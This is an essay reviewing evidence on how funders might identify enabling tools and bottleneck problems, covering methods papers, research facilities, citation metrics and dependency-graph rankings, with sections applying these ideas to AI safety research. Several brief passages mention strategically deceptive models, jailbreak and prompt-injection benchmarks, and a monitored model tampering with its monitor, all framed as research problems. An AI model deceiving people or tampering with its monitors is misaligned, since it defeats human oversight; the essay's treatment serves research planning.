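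By this measure, methods papers rose from about 20% of the literature in 1980 to about 40% in 2019. The rise was steepest around 1990. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the share of methods papers grew by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. Krauss and colleagues attribute the change to cheap computers, the spread of statistical software, digital instruments and larger datasets. Some of it may also reflect a change in wording, since a program that looks for words such as "algorithm" will find more methods papers if authors begin to describe the computing behind ordinary results.

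Their comparison of citation levels is more useful for setting priorities. After adjusting for discipline and year, they sampled the top 1% and bottom 1% of papers, and narrow bands around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Methods papers made up 30% to 50% of every group, including the least cited. If new methods reliably opened up later research, we would expect few methods papers in that group.

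In the most favourable case that these figures allow, methods papers are 50% of the top group and 30% of the bottom one. By a rough calculation, learning that a paper is a methods paper would then multiply the odds that it belongs to the top group rather than the bottom one by 50/30, or about 1.7. This is useful evidence but leaves most of the uncertainty in place. Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a paper enables other work, and a few methods papers are among the most cited works ever published. Still, a funder who favoured methods papers as a class would pay for many techniques that few people went on to use.

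Krauss and colleagues interpret their results as showing that the availability of new methods sets the pace of progress. The study didn't measure that pace. The share of methods papers doubled in four decades, but we would need a separate measure of discoveries to know whether discoveries became more frequent as a result.

### Large facilities and research software

Particle accelerators, neutron sources and synchrotrons (powerful X-ray machines) offer a better test, because the same scientist often publishes some papers that use them and others that don't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific tools and Innovation*, collected 310,086 papers from the websites of 88 such facilities. They also found about three million other papers by the same last authors, who in many fields lead the research team.

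They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. After adjusting for factors such as team size, field and year, they estimated that a paper had a 37.92% chance of being novel if it used a facility and a 36.41% chance if it did not, or about 15 extra novel papers per thousand. Papers that used a facility also drew on a slightly wider range of fields, with an average score of 0.141, compared with 0.138 for papers that did not.

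When Zhang and colleagues did not hold the author fixed, the coefficient for using a facility rose from 0.084 to 0.107, so part of the apparent benefit probably came from the sort of scientists who get access. Holding the author fixed does not remove bias from how projects are selected. Scientists compete for time on these machines, and the committees may choose each scientist's most original projects, which leaves the same person's routine work in the comparison group. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a correlation for this reason, and suggest comparing successful applicants with unsuccessful ones.

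The association was larger outside physics. In the health sciences, the chance of novelty was 62.3% with a facility and 57.7% without. In the social sciences, it was 43.7% with a facility and 30.1% without, although this estimate is much less certain because it rests on only 26,000 papers. Perhaps an established tool adds more novelty when it reaches a field that has not used it before. But an archaeologist who uses a synchrotron will cite an unusual mixture of journals, so the measure may reflect the use of a borrowed tool rather than any discovery made with it.

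Judging a tool by how many people use it can be misleading, as software shows. Wu and Murray (2026), in *The software space of science*, mapped 520 programs across fields, using mentions in 1.3 million papers published between 2004 and 2021. The most common was SPSS, a statistics package, with 329,080 mentions. Researchers clearly relied on it, but many could have done the same analysis in R or Stata, which were also among the most common programs. The number of mentions shows how often scientists chose SPSS, but very little about how long their work would have been delayed without it.

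Popular tools can also stay in use for reasons unrelated to quality. Geneticists still use Excel even though its default settings turn some gene names, such as SEPT2, into dates. Wu and Murray attribute such persistence to programs becoming part of a community's habits, file formats and equipment. Researchers also combine programs, using one to align DNA sequences, another to compare gene activity and a third to draw the figures, so even a good new tool may have little effect if it does not work with the others. Over the period, the typical field kept a growing share of its specialized software from one set of years to the next, which may mean that it is getting harder for new programs to gain users.

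### Changing access to an existing tool

Ideally, someone would test this by giving a new tool to some laboratories at random and withholding it from others. Economists have found two situations in the life sciences that come fairly close. In both, other researchers' access to an existing discovery changed.

The simplest way to analyse such a change is the difference-in-differences method. Researchers measure how much later work builds on the affected discoveries, before and after the change, and do the same for similar discoveries that it did not affect:

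effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group)

Subtracting the second change removes any change common to both groups, such as general growth in the field. The method works if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, applied it to biological resource centres, which store materials such as cells and microbes, check that they are correctly labelled and supply them to researchers. Biologists often need the same materials as the original team to extend a published result. MIT News describes the centres as "living libraries" and quotes Stern as saying that producing a piece of knowledge "doesn't necessarily mean that it can be used by others".

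Materials that reach a centre may be more valuable to begin with, so comparing them with materials outside the centres would be misleading. Furman and Stern therefore studied materials that moved between institutions for reasons unrelated to their scientific promise. They found that effective institutions increased the influence of individual discoveries on later research. Because the discoveries themselves had not changed, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than a list of materials that famous scientists used.

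The other study is about mice engineered to lack a gene or develop a disease, which biologists use to study what the gene does or how the disease progresses. The chemical company DuPont controlled broad patents on two important technologies: the Oncomouse, which is prone to cancer, and Cre-lox, which Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues describe as a way to switch genes on inside particular types of cell. According to lecture slides from the Collège de France, DuPont imposed strict licences even on academics and asked for "reach-through" royalties, a share of the income from anything they later developed. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with DuPont that, according to the American Economic Association, dramatically reduced the cost of using these methods.

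*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) linked engineered mice to the papers that introduced them, and compared mice covered by the agreements with mice that were not. Some of the mice not covered had been freely available all along, such as knock-out mice, in which researchers have turned off a single gene. Follow-on research with the covered mice rose significantly after the agreements, and much of the increase came from scientists exploring a wider variety of questions.

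AcaWiki's *Of mice and academics*, a summary of the study, adds that most of the new citations came from researchers who had not cited that mouse paper before. Scientists had hardly been able to share Cre-lox mice before the agreements, and citations to papers on these mice rose most in basic research journals. For the Oncomouse, the larger rise was in applied journals. This pattern is reassuring because it matches what had been hard to do, and a general fashion for mouse research would not obviously produce it.

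This method can overstate how much the agreements increased research as a whole, because some scientists may simply have switched mice. Suppose that without the agreements, each group of mouse papers would have gone from 10 citations a year to 13. With them, one citation moves from the unaffected group to the affected one because a scientist switches to a mouse that has become cheaper, and one citation is new. The affected group then rises to 15 and the other to only 12. The difference-in-differences estimate is 5 − 2 = 3, but the agreements added only one citation overall. The study's evidence of new people and new topics makes it less likely that switching explains the whole effect, but citations alone cannot rule that out. A citation also does not prove that the work led to a discovery.

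### Access, certification and invention

Neither study estimates the value of inventing a tool. The mouse study compares harder and easier terms of access to a mouse that already existed. It does show that credit for "the tool" is often credit for both inventing it and making it available.

The effect of certification is harder to isolate. A resource centre both checks materials and distributes them, so Furman and Stern's result could come from either activity or from both together. The agreements with DuPont changed the terms of access to the mice but did not involve certifying them, so the mouse study is better evidence that access matters by itself.

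*Of Mice and Academics* reports that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, despite a common worry that easier access will discourage inventors. This is encouraging for tools that academics develop with public grants. A company deciding whether to spend its own money on a tool like Cre-lox might respond differently, and that response would perhaps appear only after many years.

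A field can also borrow a method instead of inventing one. *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge and the field's influential empirical methods* (Krauss, 2024) names new methods as the main driver of prize-winning economics, but also shows that economists took many of them from fields such as public health. Medical researchers had run a randomized controlled trial in 1948, but according to Krauss's *Discovery tools*, the method changed economics only after economists imported it in the early 2000s. During that half century, a funder with an accurate list of unsolved problems in economics would have known that economists needed better evidence about cause and effect, but might still have looked for someone to invent a method that medicine already had.

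Deception research in AI safety may be short of models whose deception has been certified. Researchers already have models that misbehave on cue, but lack the evidence of strategic deception that Smith and colleagues asked for. Another hundred such models would not help much. A smaller collection might, if each model came with good evidence of why it behaves as it does and outside researchers could easily obtain the models. The collection's effect would also be fairly easy to study. If its models were released in batches, in random order, researchers could compare later work on the early batches with work on those still waiting to be released.

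## Can citation data find the papers that later work depended on?

Almost every research paper ends with a list of the earlier works it cites. Databases now connect these lists across tens of millions of papers, so anyone can look up which papers later researchers cited, without the months of interviews that Project Hindsight needed. But researchers also cite papers they could have done their work without, so the most-cited papers in a field are not necessarily its enabling discoveries.

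Citation measures identify many of the papers that experts regard as landmarks, sometimes within a few years of publication. They are much weaker evidence that later work needed those papers. They are weaker still as a guide to bottleneck problems, because an unsolved problem has no solution to cite.

### Citation counts and PageRank

The simplest measure is a paper's citation count. It treats all citations alike and favours older papers, which have had longer to collect them.

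PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages, gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves important. It models a reader who starts at a random paper and then repeatedly either follows a reference in the current paper or jumps to another random paper. A paper's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends on it. *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality* (Mariani, Medo and Zhang, 2016) tested a version in which the reader follows a reference half the time. A paper with ten references therefore passes a twentieth of its score to each of them, while a paper with 50 references passes a hundredth to each.

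References point back in time, so the imaginary reader drifts towards old papers. Mariani and colleagues measured the drift in 449,935 papers that the American Physical Society published between 1893 and 2009. The oldest fortieth of the papers held 4.6 times their fair share of places in the top 1%, and the newest fortieth held none. To correct for age, they compared each paper with about 1,000 others from around the same time:

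rescaled score = (p − μ) / σ

Here p is the paper's PageRank, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of PageRank in the comparison group. A score of 3 means the paper's PageRank is three standard deviations above the average for its contemporaries.

Mariani and colleagues tested whether rescaled PageRank could find 87 Milestone Letters, papers in *Physical Review Letters* that the journal's editors selected for announcing significant discoveries or opening new areas of research. They calculated how high each paper would have ranked in every year after its publication. On average, rescaled PageRank placed the milestones higher than citation counts did at every age. It also ranked them much higher than ordinary PageRank did at first, but this advantage disappeared after 15 to 18 years. CiteRank, a variant that sends the reader to recent papers more often, did slightly better than rescaled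 PageRank in the first few years but much worse later. The results were similar for 67 papers that had led to Nobel Prizes.

This is good evidence that it matters who cites a paper as well as how many do. But Mariani and colleagues left open how many of the other high-ranking papers were false alarms. Only four of the top 15 papers by rescaled PageRank were Milestone Letters, but some of the others were clearly important. The highest-ranked paper, by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham in 1965, set out a method that physicists and chemists still use to calculate how the electrons in a material behave. It could not have been a Milestone Letter because it appeared in a different journal.

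### Reference publication year spectroscopy

In reference publication year spectroscopy, an investigator collects the papers on a topic, pools their references and counts how many of the cited works date from each year. If a year's count is well above the median for the years around it, the investigator looks up which works caused the peak.

One test of the method used basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Two specialists had traced the history of its treatment through 30 key papers. Searches on the topic returned 1,948 papers, and the method found 23 of the 30 key papers among their references. A key paper counted as found if its year formed a peak and it was among the ten most-cited works from that year in at least one of four searches.

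The method helped find a source far from the subject. In the 1950s, sheep ranchers in Idaho saw many lambs born with a single eye. The cause was a chemical in a wild plant, and this chemical later led researchers to a class of drugs for the cancer. The specialists mentioned the lambs but cited only a later review, whereas the peak for 1959 came from the original veterinary report.

This was a rather generous test of whether the method can find landmarks unaided, though. The search terms came from the specialists' own article and so already reflected their view of the subject. Seven of the method's ten strongest years contained a milestone, compared with an estimated 10% by chance, but that estimate treats every year since 1827 as equally likely. Of the 21 years from 1992 to 2012, 12 contained a milestone, so picking years at random from that period would have been right more than half the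 time.

Thor, Bornmann and colleagues (2019), in *Which are the influential publications in the Web of Science subject categories*, used a stricter method to look for lasting influence. In each of 205 subjects, they counted the years from 1980 to 2017 in which a work was among the top 0.1% of references. In the study of information systems, the 1978 paper that introduced RSA encryption had the most such years, with 21. A textbook on hard computational problems had more total citations but only 19 such years.

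The top-ranked work in library and information science was *Competitive Strategy*, a business book by Michael Porter. Researchers in that field evidently cited it for decades, but their work would very likely have continued without it. The method also normally required a work to spend at least ten years in the top group, which rules out recent discoveries.

### The disruption index

A paper may collect many citations because it started something new or because it developed what was already there. The disruption index tries to distinguish these cases. It takes one paper, called the focal paper, and sorts later papers into three groups. Let i be the number that cite the focal paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and k the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. Then

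D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

D ranges from −1 to 1. It is high when later researchers cite the paper without also citing the work it built on, and negative when they usually cite both.

| i: focal paper only | j: focal paper and its references | k: its references only | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 60 | 20 | 920 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 | −0.40 |

The same 80 papers cite the focal paper in the top two rows, but D falls from 0.4 to 0.04 because 900 more papers cite something on its reference list. This happens to any paper that cites a famous work. In the bottom two rows, the score rises when it should fall, because another 100 papers cite the references but not the focal paper. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), a review, discusses this inconsistency and several other weaknesses. In one example, deleting a single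 famous reference changed a paper's score from −0.541 to −0.176. A 1937 paper with three citations has a perfect score of 1 because the database contains no references for it. Scores can also take a long time to settle, and Sumio Iijima's 1991 paper on carbon nanotubes still had no stable score after 15 years.

When the disruption index works well, it mainly reflects whether a paper has displaced the most-cited work on its own reference list, according to *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025). James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 and displaced a mistaken model with three strands instead of two. The 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, scores 0.46 and displaced an older kind of neural network.

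Both papers made a great deal of later work possible, but enabling research is different from displacing a rival. A new dataset might make a hundred projects possible without replacing anything. If its users also cited the earlier work that the dataset drew on, j would be large and D would be low, however much they needed the data. A low disruption score is therefore not a reason to drop a paper from a search for enabling discoveries.

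### Tests against experts

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, compared the index with the opinions of 20 researchers in five countries. In interviews, the researchers nominated 190 papers that had either broken with earlier work or developed it. The disruptive papers had an average score of 0.21, which would place a paper in the top 1% of 41 million. Those that developed earlier work averaged −0.011. A randomly chosen paper from the disruptive group would score higher than one from the other group about 83% of the time.

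The agreement is strong, but the test was fairly easy. Both groups contained only papers that a researcher remembered and thought worth naming, so the comparison does not show that the index can separate important papers from ordinary ones. The ten papers that researchers most often nominated as disruptive were all in the top 0.1% by citations, so a simple citation count would have found them too.

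The interviewers gave a 1987 paper on self-organized criticality, a theory of how complex systems behave, as an example of disruptive work. Their example of developing work was a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms close to absolute zero. Mariani and colleagues ranked nearly 450,000 papers, and the 1987 paper came third and the 1995 paper second. Only the 1995 paper was a Milestone Letter, so in the judgement of the journal's editors, a paper can be a milestone without being disruptive.

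*Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) tested the index on a harder task, distinguishing 39 of the milestones from the rest of the 44,812 articles that *Physical Review Letters* published between 1980 and 2002. The milestones scored about 0.13, or one standard deviation, higher than the other papers. A modified index did better. It reduces the effect of a single famous reference by counting a paper in j only if that paper cites at least five of the focal paper's references. But plain citation counts did best, with most of the milestones in the top 1% by citations.

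Despite this success, the shortlist is long, since the top 1% of 44,812 articles is about 448 papers. If all 39 milestones had been among them, fewer than one in eleven papers on the list would have been a milestone. A funder could use such a list to choose what to read, but couldn't tell from it which papers had mattered.

Disruption scores only partly matched the judgments of biomedical experts. Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, used 120,179 papers that specialists had recommended and tagged with their reasons. According to the 2023 review, papers tagged "novel drug target" tended to have higher disruption scores, as one would hope, but papers tagged "new finding" tended to have lower ones.

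### Shared fame

A citation measure may agree with experts only because both reflect a paper's reputation. A famous paper attracts citations partly because it is famous, and it also comes to mind when an editor is drawing up a list. The editors of *Physical Review Letters* chose their milestone papers with at least ten years of hindsight, and many of the papers had connections to Nobel Prizes. Bornmann and Tekles could not rule out that the editors had also looked at citation data.

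One way to reduce this problem is to compare papers that are equally well cited. Studies of Nobel Prize papers show how much difference the choice of comparison can make. The 2023 review describes three:

- An analysis of 877 prize-winning papers found an average disruption score of 0.10, in the top 2% of papers from the same period.
- A comparison of 557 prize-winning papers with 557 others from the same journal issues found averages of 0.236 and 0.239, which is practically no difference.
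- A study of 268 papers that had won a Nobel or Lasker prize matched each one with five others that had almost the same number of citations. The prize papers tended to have lower disruption scores, although for the original index the difference could have been due to chance.

The samples covered different periods and fields, so matching doesn't explain all of the contrast. Still, the last result suggests that the index adds little to citation counts for identifying prize-winning papers.

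Fame and usefulness are related. Kohn and Sham's paper, for example, is famous because so many people use its method. But when two measures both respond to fame, we can't tell from their agreement how much of a paper's reputation comes from the work it made possible. Expert judgements recorded before a paper became well known would be a better test.

### Why a citation is not a dependency

Researchers may cite a paper because they are using its result, but they may also be disputing it, filling in background or acknowledging a colleague. Suppose that two papers each have 1,000 citations. One describes software that saved each user an afternoon, and the other describes a measurement that its users could not have made in any other way. The two papers might also have the same disruption score.

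Papers may not cite some of the work they depend on most. Li and colleagues mention the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of "obliteration by incorporation", in which a discovery becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. Few engineers, for example, would cite Newton. Review articles have a similar effect, because later authors often cite the review instead of the original work.

Even when a citation records real use, it doesn't show whether a substitute was available or how long the later work would have been delayed without the cited paper. Counts of SPSS mentions have the same problem. Estimating dependence would require sampling the citing papers and finding out what their authors would have done without the cited work. This would be slow but feasible for a few dozen papers, and citation measures are a reasonable way to choose them.

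### Are the measures early enough?

Rescaled PageRank can give a high rank to an important paper within a few years of publication. This could help a funder support follow-up work on a discovery, perhaps by paying for better software or wider access to a new method, but it comes too late for a funder deciding which unsolved problem to support. A young paper may also rank highly because of a brief burst of interest, while a "sleeping beauty", a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years before researchers take it up, will rank too low. Li and colleagues found that highly disruptive papers were more likely than papers with unusual combinations of references to be sleeping beauties.

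Forecasts for whole areas of research are more promising. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) grouped papers with similar reference lists into about 100,000 research communities, each working on a shared set of problems. It used 28 features of each community, such as its growth, its number of authors and the flow of citations between it and other communities, to predict the average number of citations its papers would receive. Earlier models of this kind had tried to predict which communities would grow unusually fast. An American intelligence programme set accuracy targets for that task, but none of its teams fully met them while it ran from 2011 to 2017. Later researchers did so in most fields.

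The newer model accounted for 67% of the variation between communities in its 2018 map and 73% in its 2021 map. The equations from the 2021 map still accounted for 60% when Murdick and Klavans applied them to the 2018 data, so the pattern seems reasonably stable. They consider this good enough to separate areas of higher and lower expected impact, but not to forecast individual breakthroughs.

The example of language models shows why such maps require caution. In the 2018 map, nine communities worked on language models, and one stood out because other communities drew on it heavily. By 2024 there were 92 communities working on them. However, Murdick and Klavans identified the outstanding community from citations it received after 2018, which a funder in 2018 would not have had.

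A bottleneck problem might not show up for two further reasons. A community needs at least 25 papers to appear on the map, so a problem that only three people are working on does not appear. The model also predicts attention partly from past attention, and papers about an unsolved problem could attract little notice even while the problem holds back a heavily cited community. The map could still help a funder decide whom to ask, since researchers in a community that many others draw on may know what is slowing them down.

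### What citation studies of AI safety show

Nobody seems to have used these measures to find out which AI safety papers later safety work depended on. Existing studies of the field's literature address other questions, and each leaves out a large part of that literature.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from searches that ended on 1 November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that can make a model fail. The review used citation counts to select influential examples for each type of risk, including methods for training image classifiers to cope with new conditions, making models forget data, and using human feedback to teach language models to follow instructions. The review is informative about peer-reviewed work on reliable machine learning. It is less informative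 about topics such as deception by advanced models, because it covered only some influential preprints and left out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where many safety researchers publish and debate ideas.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They avoided citations because they regarded them as a noisy sign of intellectual influence. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that the best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields.

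Most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, so it doesn't establish that those authors are the field's bottleneck. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths. A path through co-authors also only shows who could introduce whom, so it can't be used to identify whose results anyone needed.

The most direct evidence on citations in AI safety comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models or defences. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied all 31 benchmarks they could find on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a language model's safeguards), prompt injection (instructions that someone hides in text the model reads) and hallucination (false statements that the model presents as fact). They compared each benchmark's citations per day with the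 quality of its code and the standing of its authors.

Chu and colleagues found that a benchmark's citations tracked its authors' standing much more closely than the quality of its code. The rank correlation between citations and the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors was 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Citations had no significant correlation with standard measures of code quality. Working code did seem to matter, since benchmarks with code that ran had more citations than those with no accessible code. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes.

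The correlation does not prove that reputation drives the citations, because prominent researchers may produce more useful benchmarks. But it is a reason not to treat a safety paper's citation count as a measure of how much others needed it. Heavy citation also doesn't mean that anyone has checked a result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers in its pilot survey.

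### Forum posts, company reports and code

Much AI safety research never enters the databases that these measures use. One example is research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on safety cases for alignment from government institutes, non-profit groups and AI companies, and notes that none of it had been formally peer reviewed. A search limited to journals would miss practically all of this work, even if later safety cases relied on it heavily.

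Missing sources also distort the scores of the papers that remain. Suppose a researcher proposes an idea in a forum post, a company develops it in a technical report, and a conference paper then tests it. If the database contains only the conference paper, that paper gets credit for the whole sequence. If nothing on its reference list is in the database, j and k are both zero, and the paper scores 1, the maximum for disruption, as soon as anyone cites it. This has already happened in a Chinese index of social science papers that generally leaves out citations to work in English. According to the 2023 review, 27.5% of papers in that index had a score of 1, compared with less than 2% in fields such as mathematics and neuroscience. In AI safety, the index could give its highest scores to the papers that draw most on forum posts.

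Adding preprints, reports and posts to the data would help, but forum authors often link to a discussion or mention an idea by name without a formal reference. Someone would also have to identify when a post, a preprint and a conference paper contain the same work, or its citations would be split among three entries.

Citations alone would miss much of the interest in AI safety benchmarks. Chu and colleagues counted stars on GitHub, a software-sharing site where users can mark projects they like. The benchmarks had more stars than other projects on the same safety problems, but their papers had no more citations per day. Among the benchmarks, the rank correlation between stars and citations per day was only 0.47.

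A GitHub star may mean only that someone intended to look at a project later. The lists of packages that programs need to run are closer to a record of dependence, because a program usually fails if a package it uses is missing. A researcher could collect these lists from the code behind several hundred safety papers and see which packages recur. The people who wrote the code could then say how hard each package would be to replace.

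## How can a dependency graph rank problems?

A problem's score in a dependency graph should be its own direct value plus a share of the value of whatever it helps to solve. The simplest method is to count the arrows leaving each problem, but this ignores how much help each arrow represents and how much the problem at the other end matters.

The hard part is deciding where the arrows go and how strong they are. After that, the score is easy to calculate. Studies of patents have found that citation networks help predict which technologies will advance. The existing maps of AI safety, however, are based on their makers' judgement, and nobody seems to have tested whether progress follows the dependencies they show.

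### Adding up the value

Let d(i) be the direct value of solving problem i, and V(i) its total value. Let a(i,j) be how much solving i helps with j. One way to read a(i,j) is as the rise in the chance that somebody solves j, so 0.5 means a rise of 50 percentage points. Help with j pays off later, so a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces its value. Then

V(i) = d(i) + δ × Σⱼ a(i,j) V(j)

where Σⱼ means adding up over all the problems j that i helps. The value of i depends on the value of j, which may depend on the value of something else, so the calculation starts with the problems that help no others and works backwards.

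Here is an invented graph of four safety problems. Their direct values are 1 for measurement (reliable tests of what a model is doing), 2 for interpretability, 4 for robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) and 5 for oversight. Measurement helps interpretability by 0.5, oversight by 0.4 and robustness by 0.2. Interpretability helps oversight by 0.3.

Suppose δ is 0.8. Oversight and robustness help nothing else, so they keep their direct values of 5 and 4. For the other two,

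V(interpretability) = 2 + 0.8 × (0.3 × 5) = 3.2

V(measurement) = 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 3.2 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 4) = 4.52

| Problem | Direct value | Total at δ = 0.4 | Total at δ = 0.8 | Total at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 1 | 2.64 | 4.52 | 5.55 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 2.60 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Robustness | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Oversight | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Measurement ranks last by direct value, third when δ is 0.4, second when δ is 0.8, and first when δ is 1. It overtakes oversight when δ is about 0.89.

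A funder who discounts benefits by 10% a year and expects each step to take two years should use a δ of 0.9², or 0.81. Project Hindsight found a lag of about nine years for basic research on an assigned problem. With that lag, δ falls to about 0.39, and measurement is worth almost the same as interpretability. Steps take different lengths of time, so each arrow in a careful map would have its own discount.

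The formula multiplies every link by δ, so halving all the links has the same effect as halving δ. A funder who sets δ to 0.8 but overestimates every link by a factor of two will give measurement a score of 4.52 instead of the correct 2.64. Enthusiasts for an enabling problem could easily make this mistake, and no one could detect it from the final ranking.

Double counting is another danger. At δ = 1, measurement's score of 5.55 consists of 1 for its direct value, 3.80 for the problems one arrow away, and 0.75 for the help that reaches oversight through interpretability. Suppose the expert who put the link from measurement to oversight at 0.4 had already included the help that comes through better interpretability. Then the 0.75 is counted twice, and removing the duplicate lowers measurement's score to 4.80, which puts oversight back in first place. Anyone collecting estimates therefore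 has to ask how much A would help B if nothing in between changed.

Another difficulty is that loops can inflate the values. If interpretability also helps measurement by 0.5, each value depends on the other, and one has to solve the two equations together. At δ = 1, this extra arrow raises measurement to 7.4 and interpretability to 7.2, so both now rank above oversight. Much of that gain is spurious if each problem has one definite solution, because interpretability can't help solve measurement again once somebody has solved it.

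Loops make more sense between whole fields, which can keep improving each other. *Technology networks* examined the part of the patent network in which technologies feed one another. Technology classes in that part averaged about twice as many patent applications as classes outside it at the start of the period, and ten times as many by 2011. This fits the idea of self-reinforcing growth, although a class with more patents also has more chances to form links.

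### When a problem needs two solutions

Adding up links gives the wrong values when a problem needs two solutions together. Suppose a company can safely rely on a monitor only if it has both a good deception detector and a way to stop the monitored model from tampering with the monitor. The working monitor is worth 10, and neither solution is useful alone. If both links are 1, the formula assigns 20 units of credit instead of 10. If both are 0.5, it values the detector alone at 5 instead of 0.

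The right credit for the detector is 10 × p, where p is the chance that someone solves the tampering problem. The credit is 1 when p is 10% and 9 when p is 90%. If the two solutions were substitutes, so that either was enough, the credit would be 10 × (1 − p), which falls as p rises. A single fixed number on an arrow can't represent both cases. A mapmaker can label each point where arrows join as "and" or "or", but then has to update the values whenever the chance of finding one of the solutions changes.

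There is some evidence that joint requirements matter on a large scale. *Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) proposes that an industry needs its inputs to improve together. For example, a better car requires progress in engine software, sensors, batteries and tyres, and if software improves much faster than batteries, the battery becomes the bottleneck. The paper tests this idea on 462 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2007. For each industry, it calculates the average growth in its suppliers' productivity (output relative to all the inputs used) and how unevenly that growth was spread among them.

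Industries grew more slowly when productivity rose unevenly across their suppliers. Doubling the variance of suppliers' productivity growth was associated with growth about 0.9 percentage points slower in the industry they supplied. Patents, which are closer to research, showed a similar pattern, with less patenting in fields whose sources of ideas were advancing at very different rates. The leading bottlenecks were unglamorous industries such as basic inorganic chemicals, electronic connectors and the surface-active agents used in detergents.

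The same shock might hit an industry and its suppliers at once, which would produce a correlation without any bottleneck. As a partial check, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson used technological trends outside the United States to predict which suppliers would advance fastest, and the results were very similar. They still regard their evidence as suggestive. The size of the effect is also unsettled. In one exercise, they slowed the ten fastest industries by 20% and sped up the slower half enough to keep suppliers' average growth the same. The estimated gain in manufacturing productivity growth is 1.1 percentage points in their April 2023 draft, but 0.6 in a research brief on the study from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

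If safety research resembles manufacturing in this respect, more work on an input that is already ahead will achieve less than the formula predicts, and work on the lagging input will achieve more.

### Dividing by cost

V(i) tells a funder how good it would be to have a solution, but not whether it is worth paying for. For that, one has to multiply by the chance that the money produces a solution and divide by the cost:

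value for money = (chance of success × V(i)) / cost

Suppose that a serious attempt would cost £2 million for measurement, £4 million for interpretability, £5 million for robustness and £10 million for oversight, and that all four attempts are equally likely to succeed. At δ = 0.4, measurement ranks third by total value but first per million pounds, scoring 1.32 against 0.80 for robustness, 0.65 for interpretability and 0.50 for oversight. If the attempt on measurement is instead half as likely to succeed as the others, its score drops to 0.66 and robustness comes first. Graphs of research problems usually leave out both the cost and the chance of success, and in this example either is enough to change which problem ranks first.

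Costs also affect how to rank problems that must be solved together. The last unsolved problem in a set can be exceptionally good value for money, even if few arrows leave it. If the detector costs £1 million and protection against tampering costs £4 million, the pair is worth 10 for £5 million, or 2 per million. Once somebody else has dealt with tampering, the detector alone is worth 10 for £1 million.

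Ranking firms by their total effect on a network can give a different order from ranking them by size. *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) estimated how much research spending would rise across a whole network of firms if the government cut one firm's after-tax cost of research by 1%. Many of the top-ranked firms were very large, such as GE and Apple, but some much smaller, well-connected firms also ranked highly. Among equally central firms in the same sector, smaller ones tended to have larger total effects. The study measured research spending, so we can't infer from it whether the extra money produced discoveries.

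### What patent networks predict

Patents cite earlier patents, so economists can calculate the links between technologies instead of asking experts to draw them. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) did this in *Innovation Network* with 1.8 million American patents. They measured how often each field cited every other field between 1975 and 1994, and how long the citations took to appear. They then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004 using recent patenting in the fields it had cited.

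Two patent fields show how this works. Chemical coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology produced patents at similar rates between 1975 and 1984. The nuclear field drew about a quarter of its outside input from electrical measuring and testing, and coatings drew a similar share from a group of miscellaneous chemicals. Over the next decade, patenting grew much more slowly in electrical measuring than in those chemicals. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in the nuclear field.

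Upstream patenting accounted for 55% of the variation in patenting levels across all the fields, partly because large fields tend to stay large and to have large neighbours. For changes within each field, the figure was 14%. The lower figure is the relevant one for setting priorities, because a funder wants to know whether progress upstream will speed up a field.

Connected fields might also rise and fall together because of a shared boom, or because downstream customers demand new inputs. To check, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr made the same prediction using downstream fields, and found that upstream progress was what mattered. The results held when any single field was removed, but they depended on keeping at least some of the computer and communication fields, so the computer boom may explain part of the pattern.

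Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, set a harder test by forecasting years not used to fit their model. They fitted it to patents from 1947 to 2002 in about 650 technologies, then forecast each year from 2003 to 2017. They compared the results with a standard method that extrapolates each technology from its own past.

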